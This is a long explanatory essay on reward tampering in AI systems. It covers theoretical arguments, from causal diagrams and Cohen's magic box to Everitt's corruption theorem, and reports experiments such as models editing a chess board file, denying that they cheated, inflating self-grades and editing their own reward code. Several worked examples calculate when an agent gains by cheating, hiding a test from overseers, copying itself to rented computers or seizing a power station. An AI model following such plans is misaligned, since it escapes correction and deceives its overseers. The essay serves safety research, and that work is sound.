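The plan that earns the most reward depends on the length of the game. Suppose that visiting the user and delivering the diamond takes 10 steps, delivering the two rocks takes 15, and altering a parameter and delivering everything takes 20. In a game of 15 steps, only the learner that visits the user earns anything. In a game of 25 steps, delivering the rocks earns a reward of 20, and each of the other plans earns 15. Once the game is longer than 30 steps, altering the parameter earns the most, and its lead grows with every further step.

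### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The table works because the game is small enough to list every sensible plan. For larger systems, Everitt and colleagues draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show which events can affect which others. Squares stand for the learner's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. They say a learner has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and this would increase its observed reward.

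In the diagram, affecting something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the gridworld, the learner's first action A₁ can affect the next reward R₂ by two short paths:

$$A_1\rightarrow S_2\rightarrow R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\rightarrow \Theta_2\rightarrow R_2$$

S₂ is the state of the grid, including where the rocks and diamonds are, and Θ₂ is the pair of reward parameters. The user benefits from changes to the state and rarely cares directly about the parameters, so the designers hope the learner will earn its reward by the first path, through the state. But a learner that maximises reward will use the second path, through the parameters, if that brings more reward.

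The diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path in it shows only that one may exist. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the learner would gain nothing by changing it, although both arrows would still be there. The numbers in the table show that the incentive does exist in this game.

This kind of proof is useful for basic RLHF, where a text-only answer can't change the reward model before the model scores it, so the second path doesn't exist within that round. The path returns if developers later retrain the reward model on people's ratings of new answers, though only a learner that cared about later rounds could gain from using it.

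When the owner rates the robot directly, designers can't simply remove the path through her mind, because the robot's dinner has to affect her before she can judge it. Everitt and colleagues also use their diagrams to design agents that leave the gridworld's parameters alone, but these agents no longer maximise the reward signal in the ordinary way.

### From tampering to taking resources

A machine that receives a permanent reward of 10 could be dangerous even if it does nothing useful. If it maximises future reward, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because that would end the reward. A rat that starves while pressing a lever for electrical stimulation is a poor maximiser of future reward for the same reason, since its death ends the stimulation.

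In the second part of their study, however, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. They prove that, under what they call reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The delusion box already gives it the highest possible reward at every step, so it can increase its total only by receiving that reward for longer.

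The value a learner places on survival depends on how far ahead it looks. The table uses the household robot again, which can either earn an 8 every evening by working honestly or give itself a 10 every evening until someone permanently stops it. The table assumes that no one switches off a robot that works honestly.

| Discount factor per day | Honest work | Cheating, 10% daily risk | Cheating, 1% daily risk | Cheating, 0.1% daily risk |
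|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 53 | 92 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 800 | 92 | 503 | 910 |
| 0.999 | 8,000 | 99 | 910 | 5,003 |

A robot with a discount factor of 0 cares only about tonight's rating, so it gains nothing by protecting tomorrow's. Cutting the daily risk from 1% to 0.1% makes cheating 8% more valuable at a discount factor of 0.9, 81% more valuable at 0.99, and more than five times as valuable at 0.999. The most patient robot in the table prefers honest work to cheating even when the daily risk is 0.1%. It would behave well for longest, but it would also have the most to gain from making itself secure.

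Suppose the robot can cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% by spending ten days copying its software to rented computers, during which it earns nothing and no one stops it. At a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth about 35, much less than the 92 from cheating straight away. At 0.99, it is worth about 823, more than either the 503 from cheating straight away or the 800 from honest work.

Protecting the reward takes resources. A power cut would end the stream of 10s, so a generator, spare parts and copies of the software in other places would help. A lock on the door would also help, because the owner can pull the plug. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that more resources help with nearly any goal, even for a machine with no human lust for power. A machine whose only goal is to keep its reward at the maximum could therefore compete with people for electricity, computers and control.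 If the reward has no maximum, the machine has a further reason to acquire resources, since more memory can store a larger number.

This argument requires more assumptions than the argument for tampering. The learner must value reward far in the future, expect its altered signal to keep counting as reward, and understand that it runs on hardware that can break and that people can switch off. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* raises the possibility that today's kind of reinforcement learner would not meet the last condition. Such a learner doesn't model itself, so it can't protect or improve its own hardware and may never become superintelligent. It might set its reward to the maximum and then damage the computer it runs on, which would be a nuisance to its owner but no threat to anyone else.

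Even a learner that meets these conditions might stop at modest precautions. Suppose the robot has cut its daily risk to 0.1% and could try to take over the local power station. The attempt has an 80% chance of making its signal safe forever and a 20% chance of failing, in which case someone switches the robot off at once. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attempt is worth 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, less than the 910 the robot expects from staying quiet. At 0.999, the attempt is worth 8,000 and staying quiet only 5,003. A robot with a daily risk of 1% would make the attempt at either discount factor, because it expects less reward from staying quiet.

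Trying to find and switch off such a machine therefore has a mixed effect. A 10% daily risk of being caught makes honest work the best plan in the table for every robot that looks beyond tonight. But if the robot has already started cheating and can't go back to honest work, a higher risk makes a desperate escape attempt more attractive.

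## Can feedback teach a learner that the signal is not the goal?

Punishing a robot for entering its own ratings may not teach it to stop. Suppose the owner comes home, finds a 10 that she never entered, and replaces it with a 0. She wants the robot to learn not to touch the tablet, but it could just as well learn not to let her find out. The 0 is consistent with both lessons. A hundred more 0s would be too, because she can only give them when she notices the tampering.

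A learner uses the rewards and punishments it has received to work out what brings reward. All of them reach it through the channel it might tamper with, which limits what feedback can teach, even when the people giving it never make a mistake.

### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is whatever pleases the people who send it.

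Their thought experiment sets aside every flaw in human judgement. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. On the *box hypothesis*, the reward equals the number on the box, so it follows the state of the world. On the *camera hypothesis*, the reward equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward exactly. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the agent's beliefs:

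$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{box}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{camera})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{box})}$$

The last fraction is 1, so an agent that starts out 10% confident in the camera hypothesis is still 10% confident after 10,000 ordinary days.

The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart only by intervening. If it holds a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens, its reward will match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version closer to human approval, in which the reward depends on a camera that detects smiles and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

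### Six assumptions

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to disaster:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs the cost of a test against the value of the answer.
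3. It doesn't start out treating the camera hypothesis as far less plausible than the box hypothesis.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. An agent with enough ways of acting on the world probably has some way to take control of its reward permanently, even against human opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win, including a contest with people over resources.

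Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests its reward channel and discovers that tampering works. Adding the last two makes the tampering catastrophic. Cohen imagines the agent using more and more energy to protect its camera, for example to cut the risk of a comet strike from one in a million to one in ten million, when people need that energy to grow food. This happens only if the agent cares about reward far in the future, as the household robot that copied itself to rented computers did.

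Cohen supports the first assumption with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove a related result, that any agent that can generalise to goals with several steps must have learned a model that predicts its environment. The better the agent performs, the more accurate this model has to be. This makes it more likely that a very capable agent could predict what a sheet of paper would do to a camera, though it doesn't show that the agent would care about that effect.

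Cohen admits that the second assumption can fail, since he has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless designers deliberately prevent that.

### Is the test worth a day's reward?

An agent may find the test worthwhile even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is probably false. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a 10% chance and expects to run for 1,000 more days. Honest work brings a reward of 0.7 a day. If the reward follows the camera, showing the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 on it would bring 1.0 a day. The test takes one day, and if the reward follows the box, the agent gets nothing that day.

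The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.6. The gain is so much larger because the agent loses at most one day's reward if the camera hypothesis is false, but can use the discovery every day if it is true. With these rewards, the test is worthwhile whenever the agent's belief in the camera hypothesis exceeds

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.3N}$$

where N is the number of days ahead. For 1,000 days, this is about 0.23%. For five days it is about 32%, so an agent with a 10% belief that looked only five days ahead would not bother.

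As with the household robot's cheating, the risk of being caught and permanently switched off can change this calculation. The agent would lose about 700 in future reward if caught, so it would refrain if it thought the chance of that was above about 4%. But it still wouldn't know which hypothesis is true, and it would have a reason to look for a test that nobody will notice.

### What the agent learns from a punishment

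Suppose the researchers catch the agent with its sheet of paper and override the signal with a 0. This refutes the simple camera hypothesis, because the camera saw a 1. But the agent can consider a third hypothesis, that the reward equals whatever number finally reaches its memory. The table gives the reward each hypothesis predicts when the box shows 0.7.

| Hypothesis about the reward | Ordinary day | Paper shows 1, nobody notices | Paper shows 1, researchers override it with 0 |
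|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the box | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Number the camera sees | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Number that reaches memory | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| *Reward the agent actually receives* | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

Only the memory hypothesis is right every time, so the researchers' correction has moved the agent's best explanation further from the box and closer to its own hardware.

The researchers would prefer the agent to believe a more elaborate hypothesis, that the reward equals the number on the box unless the agent tampers, in which case it is 0. This hypothesis correctly predicts the punishment, but a single unnoticed success would refute it. Even if the researchers caught every attempt, the evidence would fit this hypothesis only as well as it fits the memory hypothesis. Punishment can therefore remove the incentive to tamper, but it can't give the agent evidence that the number in its memory is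 not what counts.

An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested showing the agent the sheet of paper a few times during training and telling it that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that people would have to tell it through some physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then believe that the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. That belief is slightly more complicated than the original camera hypothesis, while the box hypothesis stays the same. Cohen thought many such additions might eventually make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and said he would like people to investigate this.

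The additions may have to outweigh a very long future. Some idealised learners, including AIXI, halve their belief in a hypothesis for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. With a 10% belief, six extra digits would be enough to make the test a bad bet if there were 1,000 days ahead, and 16 would be enough if there were a million. An agent that already knows about cameras and buttons in detail might need very few digits to add "unless someone presses the button".

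### What people labelled a bridge

The same ambiguity arises when people teach a machine with labels. Suppose they want it to build bridges. They show it many scenes, label each one "bridge" or "not a bridge", and train a classifier to tell them apart. The machine then tries to bring about scenes that the classifier accepts.

If the classifier works on camera images, the machine can satisfy it by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. People can add scenes with a television in front of the lens and label them "not a bridge". But they would have to think of every such trick in advance, and the machine may keep learning new ones after they finish training the classifier.

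A better design has the machine first learn a model of its surroundings, with no goal except accurate prediction. The classifier then evaluates the physical situation in that model instead of the image. This should defeat even tricks nobody thought of, because playing a video of a bridge doesn't add a bridge to that situation.

However, the labels still come from people. The classifier could learn to recognise bridges, or to recognise whatever people labelled as bridges during training. The second rule fits every label by definition, unless people give the same example both labels. More negative examples can't refute it, because once people label an example "not a bridge", the rule gives that answer too.

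Predictable mistakes count in favour of the wrong rule. Suppose that among 1,000 labelled scenes there are ten painted backdrops, and people mistake all ten for bridges. A learner that assumes the labels follow real bridges, with random errors 1% of the time, gives these labels a probability of

$$0.99^{990}\times 0.01^{10}\approx 5\times10^{-25}$$

A learner that knows people mistake painted backdrops for real bridges could predict all 1,000 labels almost perfectly. To offset that advantage, the rule about real bridges would have to be about 81 bits simpler than the rule about what people take to be bridges. Random errors wouldn't create this advantage, because neither rule could predict them.

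People could also label imaginary scenes, such as a bridge in a world with no people. Nobody in that world has labelled the bridge, so the two rules give different answers. For this to work, the machine would have to present the scenes in its model in a form people could understand. The labels would still come from people, so they couldn't rule out a broader rule, that a bridge is whatever people call a bridge when asked.

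### A proof by reversing the reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that without further assumptions no learner can reliably solve this problem. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the formal model behind the usual set-up of states, actions and rewards. They then add a corruption function C that determines what the learner observes in each state s:

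$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the observed one, both between 0 and 1. The result is a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, which covers software bugs, faulty sensors and deceived supervisors as well as wireheading. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which gives it the maximum observed reward.

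Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. In their "no free lunch" theorem, they prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof constructs two environments that the learner can't tell apart. Take any environment and replace the true reward in each state with one minus itself, so that the best states become the worst. Then change the corruption function so that it undoes this reversal before producing its output:

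$$\dot R^{-}(s)=1-\dot R(s),\qquad C^{-}_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$$

C⁻ turns 1 − Ṙ(s) back into Ṙ(s), so the learner observes the same rewards as before and therefore behaves the same way in both environments.

Suppose the learner acts for t steps and collects an expected true reward of G in the original environment. In the reversed one it collects t − G. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The most that any policy could collect in the reversed environment is then t − m. Adding the learner's regret in the two environments gives

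$$\underbrace{(M-G)}_{\text{original}}+\underbrace{\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)}_{\text{reversed}}=M-m$$

So the regret in at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. The largest regret any policy could have is M − m in the environment where that difference is greatest, and applying the argument to that environment proves the theorem.

For example, suppose the robot has 100 days and can spend each one either in the shower or baking cakes. It observes a reward of 1 for the shower and 0.7 for the cakes. In the original environment, the shower is truly worth 0 and the cakes 0.7. In the reversed environment, the shower is worth 1 and the cakes 0.3.

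| What the robot does | Regret in the original | Regret in the reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Bakes every day | 0 | 70 |
| Showers every day | 70 | 0 |
| Divides its time equally | 35 | 35 |

No plan can keep the regret below 35 in both environments. Punishing the robot for showering wouldn't help either, because a punishment is another observed reward, and some corruption function could produce the same punishment in the reversed environment.

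Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, because if there is no limit on how the reward can be corrupted, the observed reward may be unrelated to the true one. The robot's owner can rule out a world where cakes are bad and standing in the shower is good because of what she already knows about cakes and showers. The robot needs some such knowledge too, and it can't get it from the reward alone.

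### Why more cautious learners can still fail

A natural improvement is a learner that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true reward, which it tries to maximise. It would have no reason to seek out the shower if it believed the sensor was broken there. Everitt and colleagues compare such a learner with an ordinary one that maximises observed reward. Both are Bayesian, meaning they start with a probability for each possible environment and update those probabilities as they learn.

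The comparison makes the problem much easier by assuming that the learner can reach any state and stay there, that high true rewards are common, and that only a limited number of states are corrupt. Even so, whenever at least two states can be corrupt, there is a set of environments in which both learners do almost as badly as possible in the worst case. With n states that might be corrupt, the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. For the learner that seeks true reward, this result holds for almost any starting beliefs.

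To see why, suppose the cautious learner visits 100 rooms with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, then settles in the room that shows 1. It would have observed the same rewards if that room were truly worth 0.01, the room that shows 0.01 were truly worth 1, and the other 98 readings were correct. In that case, the learner stays in the worst room forever, and its regret is 0.99 per step. Whichever room it had preferred, a similar pair of errors would have made that room a terrible choice.

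This is a worst case, and the cautious learner may do well in most of the environments it considers possible. But a learner's preferences affect which corrupted rewards it encounters. A false reading of 0.01 keeps it away from a room, while a false reading of 1 attracts it, as the lagoon attracted the boat in CoastRunners.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can discover the true reward of every state if at most q states are corrupt and it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the readings are guaranteed to be correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't meet either condition unless nothing is corrupt, because the learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state. Other kinds of feedback can provide information about other states.

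As with human ratings, designers can't assume that observed rewards are always close to the true ones. In the shower, the observed reward is 1, but the true reward may be 0.

### What could favour the intended goal

Ordinary feedback supports the hypotheses equally, so the learner's starting beliefs matter a great deal, and they may favour the intended goal. Cohen accepts this for a program that only plays chess. The idea that winning brings reward is far simpler than the idea that a computer on a planet simulates chess games and stores the results. The program also has hardly any way to test the more complicated idea, since it can only move pieces.

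This defence is weaker for a household robot, which has to understand tablets, cameras and people to do its job. Cohen adds that an agent would be less capable if it became certain of one explanation when its experience supported two. That is a good reason to expect capable agents to consider the camera hypothesis, but it doesn't settle how much weight they would give it. In the calculation with 1,000 days, a weight of only 0.23% is enough, which seems easy to reach for an agent with no reason to doubt the hypothesis. But nobody has measured such a belief in a real system, and many trained systems may not represent hypotheses about their reward at all.

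Designers could instead guarantee that some readings are correct, for example by checking all the equipment in a laboratory where the robot spends part of its time. The robot would then have a reliable record of what people want in the laboratory. But the box and camera hypotheses also agree there, so the robot could draw the wrong conclusion about the world outside. It would also have to take the designers' guarantee on trust. It couldn't learn from feedback that the guarantee was true, because its rewards would look the same if the guarantee were false.

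Another option is to end the rewards before the agent starts work. The test would then be useless, because an agent that knows it will receive no more rewards can't learn anything by covering the camera. If it still tried to maximise the reward it would have received, it would have to allow for both hypotheses. If it assigned 90% probability to the box and 10% to the camera, it might improve the world and also keep a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. That could be much better for people than having an agent that cared only about the paper, although it might devote far too many resources to protecting the paper. The agent also couldn't learn from feedback about new tasks, which is a serious drawback for a household assistant.

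Finally, an agent may understand that tampering would work and still decide against it. Suppose the robot has only earned its ratings honestly, and has come to value clean floors and a contented owner. When it considers entering a 10 itself, it judges the plan by those values, sees that the floor would still be dirty, and rejects the plan. Similarly, a person can believe that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse to take it. The argument about the magic box doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agent isn't trying to find out what produces reward so that it can get more.

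This protection could disappear after one accident. If the robot brushes against the tablet while dusting, enters a 10 and is rewarded for it, ordinary reinforcement learning will make it more likely to touch the tablet again. Even without such an accident, the robot may also have come to value part of the reward process. If it gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button that it can see, it may well come to value the button being pressed. Even if it never considered breaking open the wall to reach the wire behind the button, it would still have a reason to take the button from its owner.

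## Do trained systems actually pursue their reward?

Dewey described a learner that maximises reward by definition. A robot that values clean floors, or the press of a red button, doesn't fit that description. In practice, developers use reward to adjust a network, and only experiments can show what the network ends up pursuing.

People often conflate three claims about trained systems. A system may exploit a flaw in its task or its reward, as the boat did when it circled in the lagoon. It may tamper with the measurement when tampering is as easy as any other action. Or it may work out what its reward depends on and plan to get more, even if the task suffers. The worst outcomes in Dewey's and Cohen's arguments require a system that plans for reward.

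### What a reward does to a network

The best-known objection to the wireheading argument is AI safety researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses the reward over the finished task when it can have only one. If the task were eating pizza, such an agent would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner doesn't expect trained agents to be like this, even very capable ones.

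He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. These include PPO, a common choice for training language models, and REINFORCE, the simplest of the family. After each action, REINFORCE changes the network's parameters θ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here α is the step size, R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the recent average reward. The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken more probable. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action when the reward exceeds the baseline, and weakens it when the reward falls short. The reward only scales the update, so the network doesn't need to observe the reward, represent it or have it as a goal. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network.

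Suppose the household robot's ratings average 8. A dinner that earns a 9 strengthens the habits that produced it, and one that earns a 7 weakens them. Entering its own 10 would strengthen that behavior even more than a 9 would, but the 10 can't affect training until the robot has entered it. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of trying this on any evening, the chance that it ever does so in ten years is about 0.4%. Dewey's learner, by contrast, could work out the advantage of entering a 10 without ever having done it.

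This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reinforcement learners want reward by definition, but it is less reassuring about which tricks will turn up in training. A developer who trains a model on ten million attempts should expect a one-in-a-million trick to occur about ten times, and each success makes the next more likely.

Turner's restriction to certain algorithms has also drawn criticism. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One argument for this view is that a simple training rule can produce a network that plans and learns internally, and this inner process might aim at reward. It might also aim at something else, so knowing which algorithm the developers used isn't enough to determine whether the trained system pursues reward.

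### Can early values survive later knowledge?

Turner argued his case in an online exchange with Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who had written about how to get a machine to pursue human values. Demski agreed that "reinforcement learners seek reward by definition" falsely explains the danger. He thought the problem was the ambiguity of Cohen's magic box, which means no feedback can count against a system that pursues the feedback process itself.

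Turner replied that timing could make a difference. Suppose an agent knows nothing about its training at first and comes to value making diamonds. By the time it learns about reward, it is already doing well, so the updates may be too small to build a new motive. The loss used to fit reward models illustrates how updates can shrink. When two answers have equal scores, the loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.5. Once the right answer leads by five points, the strength is only 0.007, about 75 times weaker.

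Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. Some theory of large networks suggests that training changes the parameters so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. In that case, every candidate motive is present from the start, and the order of the evidence hardly matters. He thought this might apply more to language models than to reinforcement learning. Turner replied that the argument would wrongly rule out cases where order does matter. For example, if an agent that values diamonds found out about its training between two updates and set its own learning rate to zero, no later reward could change what it valued.

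Turner's example shows that order can matter in principle, but it requires an agent that can switch off its own learning. The favourable order is mostly unavailable for language models, because they read about reinforcement learning, graders and cheating during pretraining, before they receive their first reward. But pretraining also gives them many human habits, which are already in place when reward training begins.

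### Wanting the button

Byrnes, who described the reward button, holds a third position, which he set out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He was responding to "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. In the passages Byrnes quotes, they expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards drawn from quantities in the world such as costs, exam results and health metrics.

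To keep such agents useful, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine these quantities into a single reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the network, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning. Silver has argued that this could make agents safer. If an agent started making so many paperclips that people became distressed, their distress would change the reward and the agent would stop.

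Byrnes replies that every version of this reward can be high for the wrong reason. An agent could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to add hours of sleep, or force the user to exercise. If the reward counts reported satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report more of it, or alter the user so that they do. He adds that letting feedback choose among a hundred possible signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

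Silver argues that people can correct the reward as they go. Byrnes accepts that this works today. If a boat drives in circles, its developers switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this method to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. But an agent would try to avoid being switched off only if that served its goals, so the risk depends on what those goals are.

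Byrnes doesn't expect it to want the reward signal, at least not primarily. He expects it to want the conspicuous things in the world that used to come just before the reward. The agents he has in mind judge plans with a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward. One standard way to train it is temporal-difference learning:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big]$$

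After each step from state s to state s′, this rule moves the estimate for s towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for s′. Suppose the owner presses a red button, the robot receives a reward of 10, and the episode ends. With γ at 0.9, the value of "the button is down" settles at 10, the value of "she is reaching for the button" at 9, and the value of "she has walked in" at 8.1. The robot has never touched the wire behind the wall, so the state "the wire is shorted" might still have its starting value of 0. The value function would then give a plan to short the wire no credit, even though shorting it would bring a great deal of reward. A plan that gives the robot control of the button would still get a high score.

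An update after a bad dinner can improve the next one, but it can't undo the robot taking the button and copying itself to another computer. An aversion to wireheading can also be bad for the designer. Byrnes points out that some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward to match their values. An agent that edited its reward this way could prevent the designer from correcting it later.

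Real value functions also estimate the value of states they haven't visited, so a robot that knows what the wire does might still assign it some value. Byrnes's prediction is about agents that don't exist yet, and he excludes today's language models from it. He thinks their apparent kindness mostly comes from imitating human text and is some evidence of good behaviour. But he sees small but growing amounts of ruthlessness where reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training.

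### Exploiting a flaw

There is plenty of evidence that trained systems exploit flaws. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

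A model could do all of this without wanting reward. In the chess test, editing the board fits three explanations: the model was told to win and this was one way to comply, similar tricks had worked in training, or it expected a grader to check only the final position.

A chess test from November 2026 helps to show whether models cheat because they are determined to win at any cost or because they read their instructions loosely. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a chess engine in all 20 games. After the instructions were changed to define "your own ability", it didn't use one in any of five games. A model determined to win at any cost would have had just as much reason to keep using the engine, so a loose reading of the instructions seems to explain much of the cheating. But five games is a small sample, and a model that still cheated in a third of its games would play five in a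 row without cheating about 13% of the time.

Turner has since argued that cases like these don't contradict his claim. He says that what people call reward hacking in language models almost always involves an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. His claim was that models would not search for whatever gives the highest reward for its own sake. This distinction seems right for the chess games. It also means that his claim, even if true, offers little protection against Goodhart's law, which requires only a search that favours high scores.

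### Tampering when it is easy

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control over their reward. The models trained on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. A program scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words they share with a reference summary.

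The models trained under three conditions. In the *control* condition, the reward was the true score. In the *honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the *self-grade* condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompt, so any difference between them came from whether the grade determined the reward.

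On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. When the true score was the reward, Llama reached about 0.20. The largest gap between grade and true score was about 0.92, also on summaries. About 0.55 of that gap came from overconfidence rather than tampering, since it was present even when the grade did not affect the reward. Rewarding the grade added roughly another 0.37. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, the gap under self-grading was only about 0.20.

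Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. This failure is less obvious than Llama's because a developer who saw mostly correct answers might trust the grades.

Africa and Ting also prove that a maximiser would tamper in this situation. If honest work earns at most r per step and tampering always earns 1, then tampering now is better by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. But they trained the models with REINFORCE, which doesn't plan. A model will sometimes give itself a high grade by chance, the reward will exceed the baseline, and the update will make high grades more common. The models therefore learn to tamper, as Dewey predicted, through the reinforcement process Turner described.

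By Turner's definition, Llama came close to being a reward optimiser, since it got the reward and largely abandoned the task. But it did so only in the situation it had trained in. The researchers didn't offer it another way to raise its reward, so it's unclear whether it had learned to pursue reward in general or just to write high grades.

A natural remedy is to limit how much an agent can gain by tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with small agents in a grid world, where each had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had three "needs": to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew slowly over time. The *drive* D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At every step, the agent received a reward equal to the fall in its drive.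 Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

The agent can collect at most 0.75 in satisfaction. It also gets up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for faster solutions. Metoyer then gave the agents one extra action, which reset all three needs to zero.

Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid task, they learned in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in 0 of 20 with it. Metoyer next penalized the agents for each reset in one version of the first task.

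| Cost per reset | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – |

The trained agents were poor maximisers, so this result doesn't show that they ignored the door to maximise their satisfaction. The best plan resets the needs once or twice and still reaches the goal, for a total discounted reward of at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The trained agents collected about 0.7. Their choices stayed close to random, and in the version in the table they used the reset less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions, which would use it on 14% of steps. Metoyer cautiously concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, and he doesn't go as far as saying that they learned to tamper.

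A reset probably did much of its damage by cancelling the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which otherwise guide the agent towards the goal. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no satisfaction reward learned the task in 11 of 20 runs. Whatever the mechanism, an easy way to tamper can ruin training even when a perfect reward maximiser would have done the task. The penalty worked because Metoyer knew which action was tampering and could penalise every use, whereas the owner of a household robot can't penalise a trick she hasn't thought of.

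Neither experiment shows tampering spreading to new situations, but Denison and colleagues (2024) found that it can, as Metoyer notes. They trained language models in environments they could game, beginning with opportunities for flattery, and the models sometimes later edited the code that set their own reward. So a developer who tolerates small, familiar kinds of cheating in training may get tampering that nobody rewarded directly.

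### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They mainly tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

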